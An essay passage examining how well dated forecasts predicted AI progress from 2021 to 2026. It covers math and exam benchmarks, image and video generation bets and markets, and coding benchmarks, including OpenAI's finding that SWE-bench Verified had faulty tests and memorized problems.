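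| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from high-school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something-Something v2 | Recognise what is happening in a short video | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classify small pictures that have tiny changes designed to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

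Both language outcomes fell above the contestants' 90% intervals, so the contestants had given scores that high less than a 5% chance, a surprisal of more than 4.3 bits in each case. Both vision outcomes fell inside the intervals.

The contestants underestimated progress on MATH by much more than progress on MMLU. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the MMLU record as 44% when the contest began, so the contestants expected a gain of 13 points and the actual gain was nearly twice that. On MATH, they expected the record to rise from 6.9% by about 6 points, and it rose by 43.

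The contestants were nearly right about video and too optimistic about altered pictures, so a general tendency to underestimate AI can't explain this pattern. Progress in language models is the obvious explanation, but the two language benchmarks were also new. MMLU was published in 2020 and MATH in 2021, and researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, while they had worked on CIFAR-10 for over a decade. A low score on a new test may only mean that few people have tried it. One reader of Steinhardt's review gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. Four benchmarks are too few to tell whether the contestants misjudged language or new tests.

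Steinhardt concluded instead that AI's abilities were improving faster than its safety. Resistance to altered pictures, which he counted as a safety property, was the only one of the four measures to fall short of the forecast. It fell short by 3.8 points, which is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

The contestants' central forecasts for MATH in later years were 21% in June 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the score of 50.3% came about three years early. At the time, Steinhardt thought even this predicted progress was surprisingly fast. By 2025 the best models scored over 97% on a 500-problem subset of the test.

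### What forecasters could know about MATH in 2021

Steinhardt had helped to create MATH, and the paper that introduced it gave good reasons to expect slow progress. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems, each with a short final answer that a program can check. They gave six university students an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

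Larger models hardly did better than small ones. The largest GPT-3 scored 5.2%. The highest score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2 less than a hundredth as large, which Hendrycks and colleagues had first trained on millions of practice exercises. They extrapolated from the effect of size and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to reach 40%, while GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹. They concluded that bigger models would not be enough and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

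"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before giving an answer. The written steps were often coherent and on topic but didn't lead to the right answer. Readers in the summer of 2021 had little reason to think that the same method would soon contribute to a much higher score.

### How Minerva raised the record

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues built it by further training PaLM, Google's largest general language model at the time, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematical notation (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). The usual programs for cleaning web text delete much of that notation, so the training text may include the words around an equation but not the equation. The team rewrote the cleaning process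 to keep the notation.

To test the model, the team showed it four problems with worked solutions, then gave it a new problem. The model wrote out a solution step by step and ended with an answer. For the final score, it attempted each problem 64 times and the most common answer counted, a method called majority voting.

Voting works when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer in more than 5%. In 64 attempts, the right answer appears about 19 times and the most common wrong answer about 3 times, so the vote is almost always correct, even though any one attempt would probably fail. Voting does harm when many attempts share a mistake. If the model gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, that answer usually wins.

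Lewkowycz and colleagues trained Minerva in three sizes, so it is possible to see how much each change added to the score on MATH:

| | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| After mathematical training | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| With majority voting as well | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

The largest PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and still scored only 8.8% on MATH, less than the contestants had forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that size alone would not solve MATH. At the largest size, mathematical training added 25 points to the score and voting added another 17. The smallest Minerva, with voting, scored almost three times as high as the largest PaLM, which was more than 60 times its size. The table doesn't show how much writing solutions step by step helped, because every model in it did so.

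Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced the model in *Minerva*, where they recalled a common belief that solving such problems would require big changes to the design of networks, outside tools such as a calculator, or perhaps "a more profound paradigm shift". Minerva used none of these. Its team had improved the training data and borrowed two techniques, step-by-step prompting and majority voting, from other researchers' papers, most of which came out after the contestants had made their forecasts. A forecaster in August 2021 might have guessed that someone would find a few simple improvements within a year, but couldn't have listed them.

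The score slightly overstates Minerva's ability because the test checks only the final answer. Dyer and Gur-Ari found that solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning made up less than 8% of the medium-sized model's results. Even if the largest model had this problem at the same rate, its score would still have been far above the forecast.

The Minerva team also tested davinci-002, a model that OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1%. Other researchers had published results for it on only 90 of the problems, so the official record before Minerva was still 6.9%. If Google had published Minerva's results one day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic, even though a publicly available model could already beat it. A published record includes only results that people have reported, so early in a benchmark's life it can be well below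 what existing models can do.

### Flaws in the contest

The contest's design may have caused some of the surprise. The prize money averaged about $20 per contestant for each question, which gave people little incentive to read technical papers. Hypermind also displayed the current record next to the forecast. One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, thought this pulled uninformed forecasters towards low numbers. He also recalled that Hypermind's cap on the width of distributions had "massively constrained" some predictions.

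The cap on a forecast's standard deviation (SD), a measure of its width, matters more for MMLU than for MATH. Eli Lifland, another contestant, had written "Why is the max SD so low???" in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated about a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU outcome without the cap. On MATH, he hadn't reached the cap. He would have given high scores somewhat more weight if he could have entered a more complicated distribution, but he thought 50.3% would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

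A separate forecast supports him on MATH. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the 2026 score. Their software did not limit how wide a forecast could be. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so it would presumably have been at a much higher percentile of any forecast they made for 2022. Better pay and better software would probably have reduced the surprise but not removed it.

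### The forecasts for June 2023

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts on 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after Minerva. A year later, the record on MATH was 69.6%, set by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics, and the record on MMLU was 86.4%, set by GPT-4 itself. The MATH result was slightly below his median, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above it, at the 66th, so neither was surprising by his forecast.

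He had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he was right for the right reasons. In *AI forecasting two years in* he compares the gains he had expected on MATH with his best guess at what happened:

| Source of improvement | Points he expected in July 2022 | His later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to combine many answers | 8, possibly 25 | None that counted |
| More mathematical training | About 5 | −1 |
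| Better step-by-step solutions | 3–5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More training text overall | Not considered | 2 |

The later estimates are rough because OpenAI published few details about GPT-4's training. They still show how a forecast can be good overall while its parts are inaccurate. Steinhardt had expected more training on mathematics to help, but GPT-4 had less of it than Minerva. He had also forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text. A better voting method did raise the score by about 10 points, but it relied on training data that the rules didn't allow.

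He had written that gains of 14 points were "easy to imagine", which would have meant a score of about 64%. His median forecast was higher because he also considered the overall trend. The actual score fell between the two, so a forecast based only on the improvements he could name would have been too low.

The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's contestants did worse than he did, although their forecasts closed four weeks later. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, and Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. The MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. They did well on MATH, where their forecast range was narrower than Steinhardt's and included the result. Some contestants may never have updated their forecasts from the year before, a possibility one commenter raised.

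Two successful forecasts are not much evidence, but other forecasters also seem to have adjusted. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts of end-of-2025 benchmark scores in the AI Digest survey were mostly close to the actual results.

### Superforecasters and experts

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, so its participants could have learned from Minerva, but many superforecasters missed it at first. In the opening stage, their 95th percentile forecast for the MATH record in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's score that June. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

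The adjustment wasn't large enough. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group gave to the results on MATH, on MMLU and on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension with long passages. The surprisals follow from them:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Surprisal | Domain experts | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
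| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |

The superforecasters were more surprised than the experts by the results on all three benchmarks and by the later result at the Mathematical Olympiad. The experts also underestimated progress, but an outcome they had given a 43.5% probability was hardly a surprise. Steinhardt ranked the experts higher in 2023, before the questions had resolved, by comparing both groups' forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. He suspected that some of the experts' advantage came from knowing about Minerva sooner.

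Over all 38 resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So, as in the Hypermind contest, general pessimism about technology can't explain why both groups underestimated language models.

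Across all topics, individual XPT participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which both rules predict well, so the results don't show that extrapolation would have predicted the progress of language models. On MATH, the no-change rule would have given 6.9% for June 2022, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already extended the trend in model size to an impractical 10³⁵ parameters. Extrapolation depends on which quantity is chosen, and model size was the wrong choice in 2021.

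Some forecasts about language models were too high. Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the best score on the hardest QuALITY questions by January 2025. The median of its 36 forecasters was 80.6, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 71.4 to 89.3. The question resolved at 69.7, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (2022). The XPT's participants had made forecasts that were too low on the same dataset, but the two questions used different scoring. A low record can also mean that few people submitted results for the newest models, as the unpublished 19.1% on MATH shows.

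### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Exam scores leave out much of what people wanted to know about language models, such as whether they could write a decent essay or answer an ordinary question. The best recorded forecasts for those abilities are the milestones in the AI Impacts survey of mid-2022. These forecasts could be tested almost immediately, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March.

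The respondents did badly. By the rulings Alexander relied on, ChatGPT alone met five milestones they had expected to take at least four years. Planned Obsolescence also counts the history essay as achieved within months of the survey, and says GPT-4 did fairly well even in college courses. Few respondents can have taken Minerva into account, because Google announced it that same summer. In any case, a mathematics score is little help in predicting when a model will write a good essay.

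Some researchers also said afterwards that they had been surprised. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who used to think that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, told an interviewer that progress had "completely caught me off guard". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been surprised by "the giant leap" in systems like ChatGPT. Neither statement compares a dated forecast with the outcome. Hofstadter's old estimate was about human-like minds, so a chatbot that writes good essays doesn't prove it wrong.

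Some of the public reaction to ChatGPT probably had more to do with access than with new abilities. Developers had been using closely related OpenAI models for months, but most people had never tried one, and ChatGPT was free and worked in a browser. Access doesn't explain the survey respondents' forecasting errors, because they had all published at leading AI conferences and had been asked what a laboratory could build within a year.

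The surprise at GPT-4 is harder to explain this way, because ChatGPT was already widely known by March 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Planned Obsolescence article with Kelsey Piper, had spoken to many researchers who were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning even after using the free version of ChatGPT. Yet GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU, close to the expert level of 89.8%, was well within the range that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had forecast eight months earlier. GPT-4 could therefore startle researchers who tried it on their own problems even though its exam score was no surprise to people who had forecast it.

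## Image and video generation, 2021 to 2026

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a program that generates images from written descriptions. It astonished many people, as GPT-4 did a year later. GPT-4's exam scores can be compared with dated forecasts, but hardly anyone had recorded a forecast about image generation.

### What people had forecast before DALL-E 2

AI Impacts did not ask about generating images from text in 2016, and it reused the same milestones in the summer of 2022, when DALL-E 2 already existed. The closest item in Alexander's lists is showing a filmed scene from a new angle, a different problem because the program starts with footage of a real place. The two vision benchmarks in the Hypermind contest tested recognising images and videos, not generating them. Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022) opened on 23 May 2022, nearly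 seven weeks after DALL-E 2 appeared.

Papers or forum threads may contain earlier predictions, but without a group forecast, nobody can say how many years early DALL-E 2 was or calculate a surprisal for it. People who followed the field had some warning, since OpenAI had shown the first DALL-E in January 2021. Its pictures were small and often crude, but it could already draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado.

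### How a description becomes a picture

DALL-E 2 draws with a diffusion model. To train one, developers add random noise to a picture and have a neural network predict the noise, as Bill Peebles, who led OpenAI's work on video, explains in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. The noisy picture at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original picture, ε is the noise, and aₜ falls from 1 to almost 0 as t rises. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. To draw something new, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The caption affects every prediction, so the picture gradually comes to match it.

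Most systems also exaggerate the caption's effect. They predict the noise twice, with and without the caption, and combine the results:

prediction = without + w · (with − without)

If w is 1, this is just the prediction with the caption. Larger values make the picture fit the caption more closely but reduce variety.

A separate network, the text encoder, turns the caption into numbers that the diffusion model can use. DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP learned to give similar numbers to a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar numbers to mismatched pairs. It could usually do this just by identifying the things in the picture. A set of training examples would rarely include both an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick and an astronaut in lipstick holding a fox, so the training rarely required CLIP to distinguish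 who was wearing the lipstick.

As with Minerva, most of the parts needed for image generation were public before anyone combined them well. Researchers had proposed diffusion models in 2015 and greatly improved them in 2020, and captioned pictures had been on the web for years. By August 2022, anyone with a good graphics card could run Stable Diffusion, a free model trained on part of a public collection of nearly six billion captioned pictures.

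### A $100 bet on five pictures

DALL-E 2 was bad at composition, which means arranging the requested objects correctly. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, it drew most of the parts but mixed up their colours and positions. He wrote in June 2022 that "a slightly better language model" would probably fix most such problems, and that he expected them to disappear within a few months. A reader called Vitor thought fixing them would require an internal model of the world and might be as hard as building human-level AI.

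Alexander and his opponent bet $100 at even odds. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image model available and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

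Alexander claimed victory after three months. Google had let him test Imagen, whose text encoder was a language model trained on ordinary text, and he judged that it got three prompts right. He also tested Parti, another Google model, which got two right and drew a correct picture for a third on its eleventh attempt, one more than the bet allowed (*Astral Codex Ten's I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*).

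Imagen did not generate images of people, so Alexander had replaced the people in his prompts with robots. This made the last prompt, about a farmer, harder to judge. He accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer".

Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, disagreed. It first showed raters the pictures and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody guessed that the robot was a farmer or that it was in a cathedral. Ten raters then judged the pictures against the prompts. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but they split evenly on whether a globe near a llama's rear was a bell on its tail. In a direct comparison, raters preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, although Alexander had given DALL-E 2 a score of zero. He withdrew his claim and waited.

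| Prompt | Imagen, 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder holding a key in its beak | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
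| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail | Yes | Split | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

GPT-4o produced all five winning pictures on the first try. Gwern ruled that Alexander had won, and counted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

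### How the criteria changed the surprise

An even bet is much like a median forecast, so the forecast here was June 2025. If Alexander's first ruling was right, the ability came three years early, and he pointed out that Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, before he and Vitor made the bet. If Surge AI was right, the ability came no more than about 17 months early. Alexander's own score for Imagen 3 would put the ability six months early. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave the same model four out of five, after only four pictures per prompt.

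The best recorded forecasts about the bet were too optimistic. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, would be satisfied by the end of 2023 that a model had won. Metaculus forecasters gave this a 90% chance, and Alexander reports that prediction markets gave it 62%. The answer was no, a surprisal of 3.3 bits for the Metaculus forecast and 1.4 bits for the markets.

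They nearly won. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, describes one DALL-E 3 picture in which the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut, and another in which the astronaut held the fox but the lipstick looked like a cherry or a tongue. Chance probably mattered too. If a model draws a scene correctly with probability q, the chance of at least one correct picture in ten is

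P = 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

If one correct picture out of ten is enough to pass a prompt, a model that gets 5% of its pictures right will pass 40% of the time, and a model that gets 20% right will pass 89% of the time. DALL-E 3 passed the farmer prompt with two correct pictures out of ten.

The wider argument was about whether AI understood composition in general. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that composition, more than anything else, was what he meant when he said AI had hit a wall. Three years later, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row to draw a new scene that included a five-legged dog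 and a three-headed bear.

Both objections are fair, though training on the five prompts can't explain all of GPT-4o's success, since Marcus found that it handled some new combinations well. Alexander also found a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong. He was roughly right about the remedy, because GPT-4o's language model generates the picture itself, but he had expected this within months and it took almost three years.

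Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That forecast remains open, but they now take more effort to find. One of his examples in 2022 was a horse riding an astronaut. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle, though the astronaut had oddly long toes.

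### From short clips to films

Video models extend the same method from single pictures to sequences of frames. Meta's Make-A-Video, announced in September 2022, used captioned pictures to learn what things look like and uncaptioned videos to learn how they move.

| System | Date | Typical or maximum clip | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-A-Video (Meta) | September 2022 | A few seconds | No |
| Sora (OpenAI) | February 2024 | Up to a minute | No |
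| Veo 3 (Google) | May 2025 | 8 seconds | Yes |
| Leading models | November 2026 | 15–30 seconds | Yes |

The last row comes from gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Clip length is a poor measure of progress, since OpenAI's best Sora demonstrations were longer than the standard clip of almost three years later. Longer clips take a lot of computation because a model that removes noise from a whole video at once has to keep every frame consistent with all the others. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* describes one alternative, generating a frame at a time, which limits the computation at each step.

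No group forecast seems to cover when a model would first produce a realistic minute of video. Most recorded forecasts are about whole films, and most of those are still open. One whose deadline has passed came from Joe Russo, who co-directed two *Avengers* films. In 2023 he predicted a fully AI-generated film within two years, according to AInauten's *Three Years Ago Today*.

Alexander asked the most popular question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The question, *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full…*, requires AI to turn a prompt into something roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film. It can be used to test how far impressive new systems changed people's forecasts.

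Sora was the main AI excitement of February 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), but it raised the market's forecast only from about 30% to 40%. That is an increase in the odds by a factor of about 1.6, so traders treated Sora as fairly weak evidence. One trader who had bet heavily against the film commented on Astral Codex Ten that Sora was roughly what they had expected. The picture quality was very good, but people sank into the ground or changed clothes mid-scene.

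In May 2025, just after Veo 3 came out, the Manifold forecast stood at 38%, and a trader commenting on the market called one AI video "really spooky good". The forecast was 26% in April 2026, and Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists it at 32% that June. Better systems kept coming out, but the deadline was also getting closer.

Public astonishment at Sora and Veo 3 is therefore poor evidence that recorded forecasts were wrong. The steady market doesn't prove that traders saw Sora coming either, because nobody had asked them to predict Sora itself, and the trader who had expected something like it said so only afterwards.

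Quality standards matter as much here as they did in the image bet. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality…* requires a film only about as good as *The Room*, a famously bad drama, and traders gave it a 68% chance. Manifold's *Will it be possible to generate a 1h+ movie from a book in 2025?* also allowed visible flaws, as long as most people found the film somewhat entertaining. Its 19 traders gave it a 20% chance in August 2025.

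### Films made in 2026

A hobbyist attempted almost exactly that in July 2026. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned and supervised an adaptation of a 1908 horror novel, using a dozen models from five companies. The finished film lasts 108 minutes, and its maker calls it a failure. The first storyboard was 49 minutes long. Of 6,358 clips, 13% were good enough to use, and many of those still had faults, such as characters announcing a waterfall while looking the other way. Generating all the footage at one Google model's price would have cost about $5,100, which is very cheap for a film, though expensive for a hobby.

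In 2024 Alexander suggested that a language model could write an outline in 100 parts and Sora could generate video for each part, which he thought would need only gradual improvements. Agents can now carry out most of that plan, but scenes that look plausible on their own still don't fit together. A commenter on the hobbyist's article wrote that progress in 2026 was slower than expected because the leading laboratories had stopped competing to have the best video generator. If so, the delay is similar to those in the game milestones that were reached late.

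With enough human work, AI images are already good enough for cinemas. Chen Xi (2026), in *China's first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday*, reports that *Sanxingdui*, due for release on 23 October, took more than two years to make. Its makers generated over 1.2 million preliminary images and remade the film from start to finish at least five times. On 5 December, CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) called *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, an American science-fiction film, the first. AI made every image in that film, but it has human voices and a crew of about 31, according to *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026).

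Neither film settles the Manifold question, which requires AI to make the film from a prompt. They may come closer to satisfying a question about "wholly AI-generated" films, depending on whether planning, editing and voice acting count as generation. Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) also requires that critics like the result.

| Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
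|---|---|---|
| Russo: a fully AI-generated film | 2025 | Late, at least for cinema releases |
| Manifold: 20% chance of a watchable film made from a book | End of 2025 | Apparently not met |
| Manifold: 32% chance of a studio-quality film from a prompt | Early 2028 | Open |
| Metaculus: a wholly AI-generated film tops a streaming service | Median June 2029 | Open |
| Metaculus: AI wholly creates an acclaimed film | Median July 2030 | Open |

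### Cotra's two video forecasts

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that there was about an 80% chance that, by the end of the year, AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a four-minute video with at least two characters, a somewhat coherent plot and no glaring visual errors. She gave about a 20% chance that, by the same date, it could make a film longer than ten minutes that she couldn't easily distinguish from the kind shown at festivals.

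By mid-August, AI had met neither standard. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several start-ups seemed to be selling the first ability, but the best examples Cotra's AI assistants could find were simple scenes, such as fish swimming. She still thought AI was on track to make the shorter video by the end of the year, and wouldn't have been very surprised if it made the longer one too. She decided she had set the two standards too close together, because making four coherent minutes might be most of the difficulty of making a good ten-minute film.

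Joining clips is a large part of that difficulty. A four-minute video needs 29 joins if each clip lasts eight seconds, but only seven if each lasts 30. If every join has an independent 95% chance of keeping the characters and setting consistent, the video succeeds 23% of the time with short clips and 70% with long ones. Longer clips help less if they contain more errors themselves.

Developers have worked on both parts of the problem since August. In September Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation* presented a system of agents meant to keep characters looking the same and stop early mistakes from spreading. In one version, *Co-Director* (2026), one agent writes the story and prepares reference pictures and a storyboard before another generates the video. In October the company Higgsfield raised its limit on video length from about one minute to more than ten, according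 to gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026).

Higgsfield's new length limit is long enough for both of Cotra's videos, but length was the easiest of her conditions to meet, and she has not yet published a final ruling on either video. The surprisal will be 2.3 bits if AI still cannot make the shorter video on 31 December, or if it has made the longer one by then.

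## Programming, 2021 to 2026

Anyone can check a program by running it, so forecasts about code are easier to score than forecasts about films. In the earliest group forecast, the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated when AI would write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. Their median answer was 2026, but Alexander dates the achievement to 2021.

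This median, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), didn't depend on how the question was worded, unlike many others in the survey. Respondents asked when the chance of success would reach 50% said in ten years, and those asked for the probability within ten years said 50%. Grace and colleagues pooled 36 answers and got a slightly earlier date, 2024, which reduces the error from five years to three. Respondents gave a 10% chance of success by 2019 and 50% by 2026. A straight line between those points gives about 21% by 2021, a surprisal of 2.2 bits.

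On a strict reading, the date of 2021 is doubtful. Respondents had to assume that the system received only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work. OpenAI's Codex, the best-known programming model of 2021, worked from descriptions in English and had trained on public code, which contains many copies of quicksort, so it may have remembered the algorithm instead of working it out. But Codex could also write functions that it had probably never seen. It solved 28.8% of HumanEval, 164 short exercises that OpenAI wrote by hand to avoid testing memory, at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) gives a score of 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

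### AlphaCode

Programming contests are much harder than HumanEval because contestants usually have to invent the algorithm as well as code it. In February 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which wrote up to a million programs for each problem. It ran them on the sample inputs in the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99% that gave wrong answers. It then grouped the remaining programs by their behaviour on further inputs and submitted at most ten. It finished near the middle on average in ten contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 entrants.

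No group forecast seems to have covered contest programming before AlphaCode. Mike Mirzayanov, who founded Codeforces, said afterwards that AlphaCode's result exceeded his expectations, but he had not published a predicted date to compare it with.

The 2022 AI Impacts survey is better evidence. A few months before it, DeepMind had announced a system that solved much harder programming problems, yet respondents did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until 2025.

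### Three forecasts for the end of 2025

By the time of the AI Digest survey, at the turn of 2025, forecasters were predicting scores on much more practical tests. Epoch AI reports these medians and outcomes:

| Benchmark | Task | Best known score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real Python software | 71.7% (55% before o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
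| Cybench | Break into deliberately vulnerable programs | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | Improve machine-learning code | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a user's report of a problem and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. The model must change the code so that it passes all of a set of tests the model can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is correctly fixed, while others check that everything else still works.

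Cybench's tasks come from professional hacking contests, and a model has to complete each one without hints about the steps. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems, such as fine-tuning GPT-2 or speeding up code for a graphics processor. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means the level human experts reached. Models can score higher than 1, but the best possible average is about 1.82. Some respondents forecast higher scores than that, apparently because they hadn't considered the limit.

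The RE-Bench forecast was very accurate, but the other two were less accurate. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Many stressed how hard the tasks were but did not extrapolate the existing trend. Many also thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

Respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to climb quickly towards 90%, as benchmark scores often do once they pass the halfway mark. They also argued that its problems suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that laboratories were working hard to raise scores on this benchmark. Epoch AI's analyst found all these arguments sound and was puzzled that the score had stopped near 81%.

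### What was wrong with SWE-bench Verified

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, offers a likely answer. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

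Some tests depended on details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix failed if it used another name for that function. Other tests checked more than the description asked for. One description asked for a single repair, but its tests also checked two others that the original programmer had made at the same time.

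If nobody could fairly solve those 82 problems, the highest fair score was about 84%, or 418 problems. The median forecast of 88%, or 440 problems, could therefore come true only if a model passed at least 22 problems with faulty tests. The actual record was 80.9%, or about 404 problems, which is close to the fair maximum. Respondents therefore seem to have overrated the test more than they overrated AI. They had good reason to trust it, because OpenAI had built it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the best 500.

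Epoch AI had considered this explanation and doubted it. Other analyses put the share of faulty problems at 5–10%, and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. Leaked answers could account for much of the difference. The problems come from public software that AI developers use as training data, so a model may have seen the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's engineers considered almost impossible. For one, the model's written reasoning named a required setting that it had apparently learned from the software's release notes.

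OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether three models had memorized the problems. All three reproduced parts of some descriptions or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and exact fix when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and less serious cases of memorization. Anthropic held the record on the old benchmark, so OpenAI had a motive to retire it, but OpenAI published enough examples for others to check its findings.

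Even a perfect set of tests leaves out much of what programmers care about, such as whether a change is easy to read or repeats code that exists elsewhere in the project. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. In Anthropic's comparison that November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

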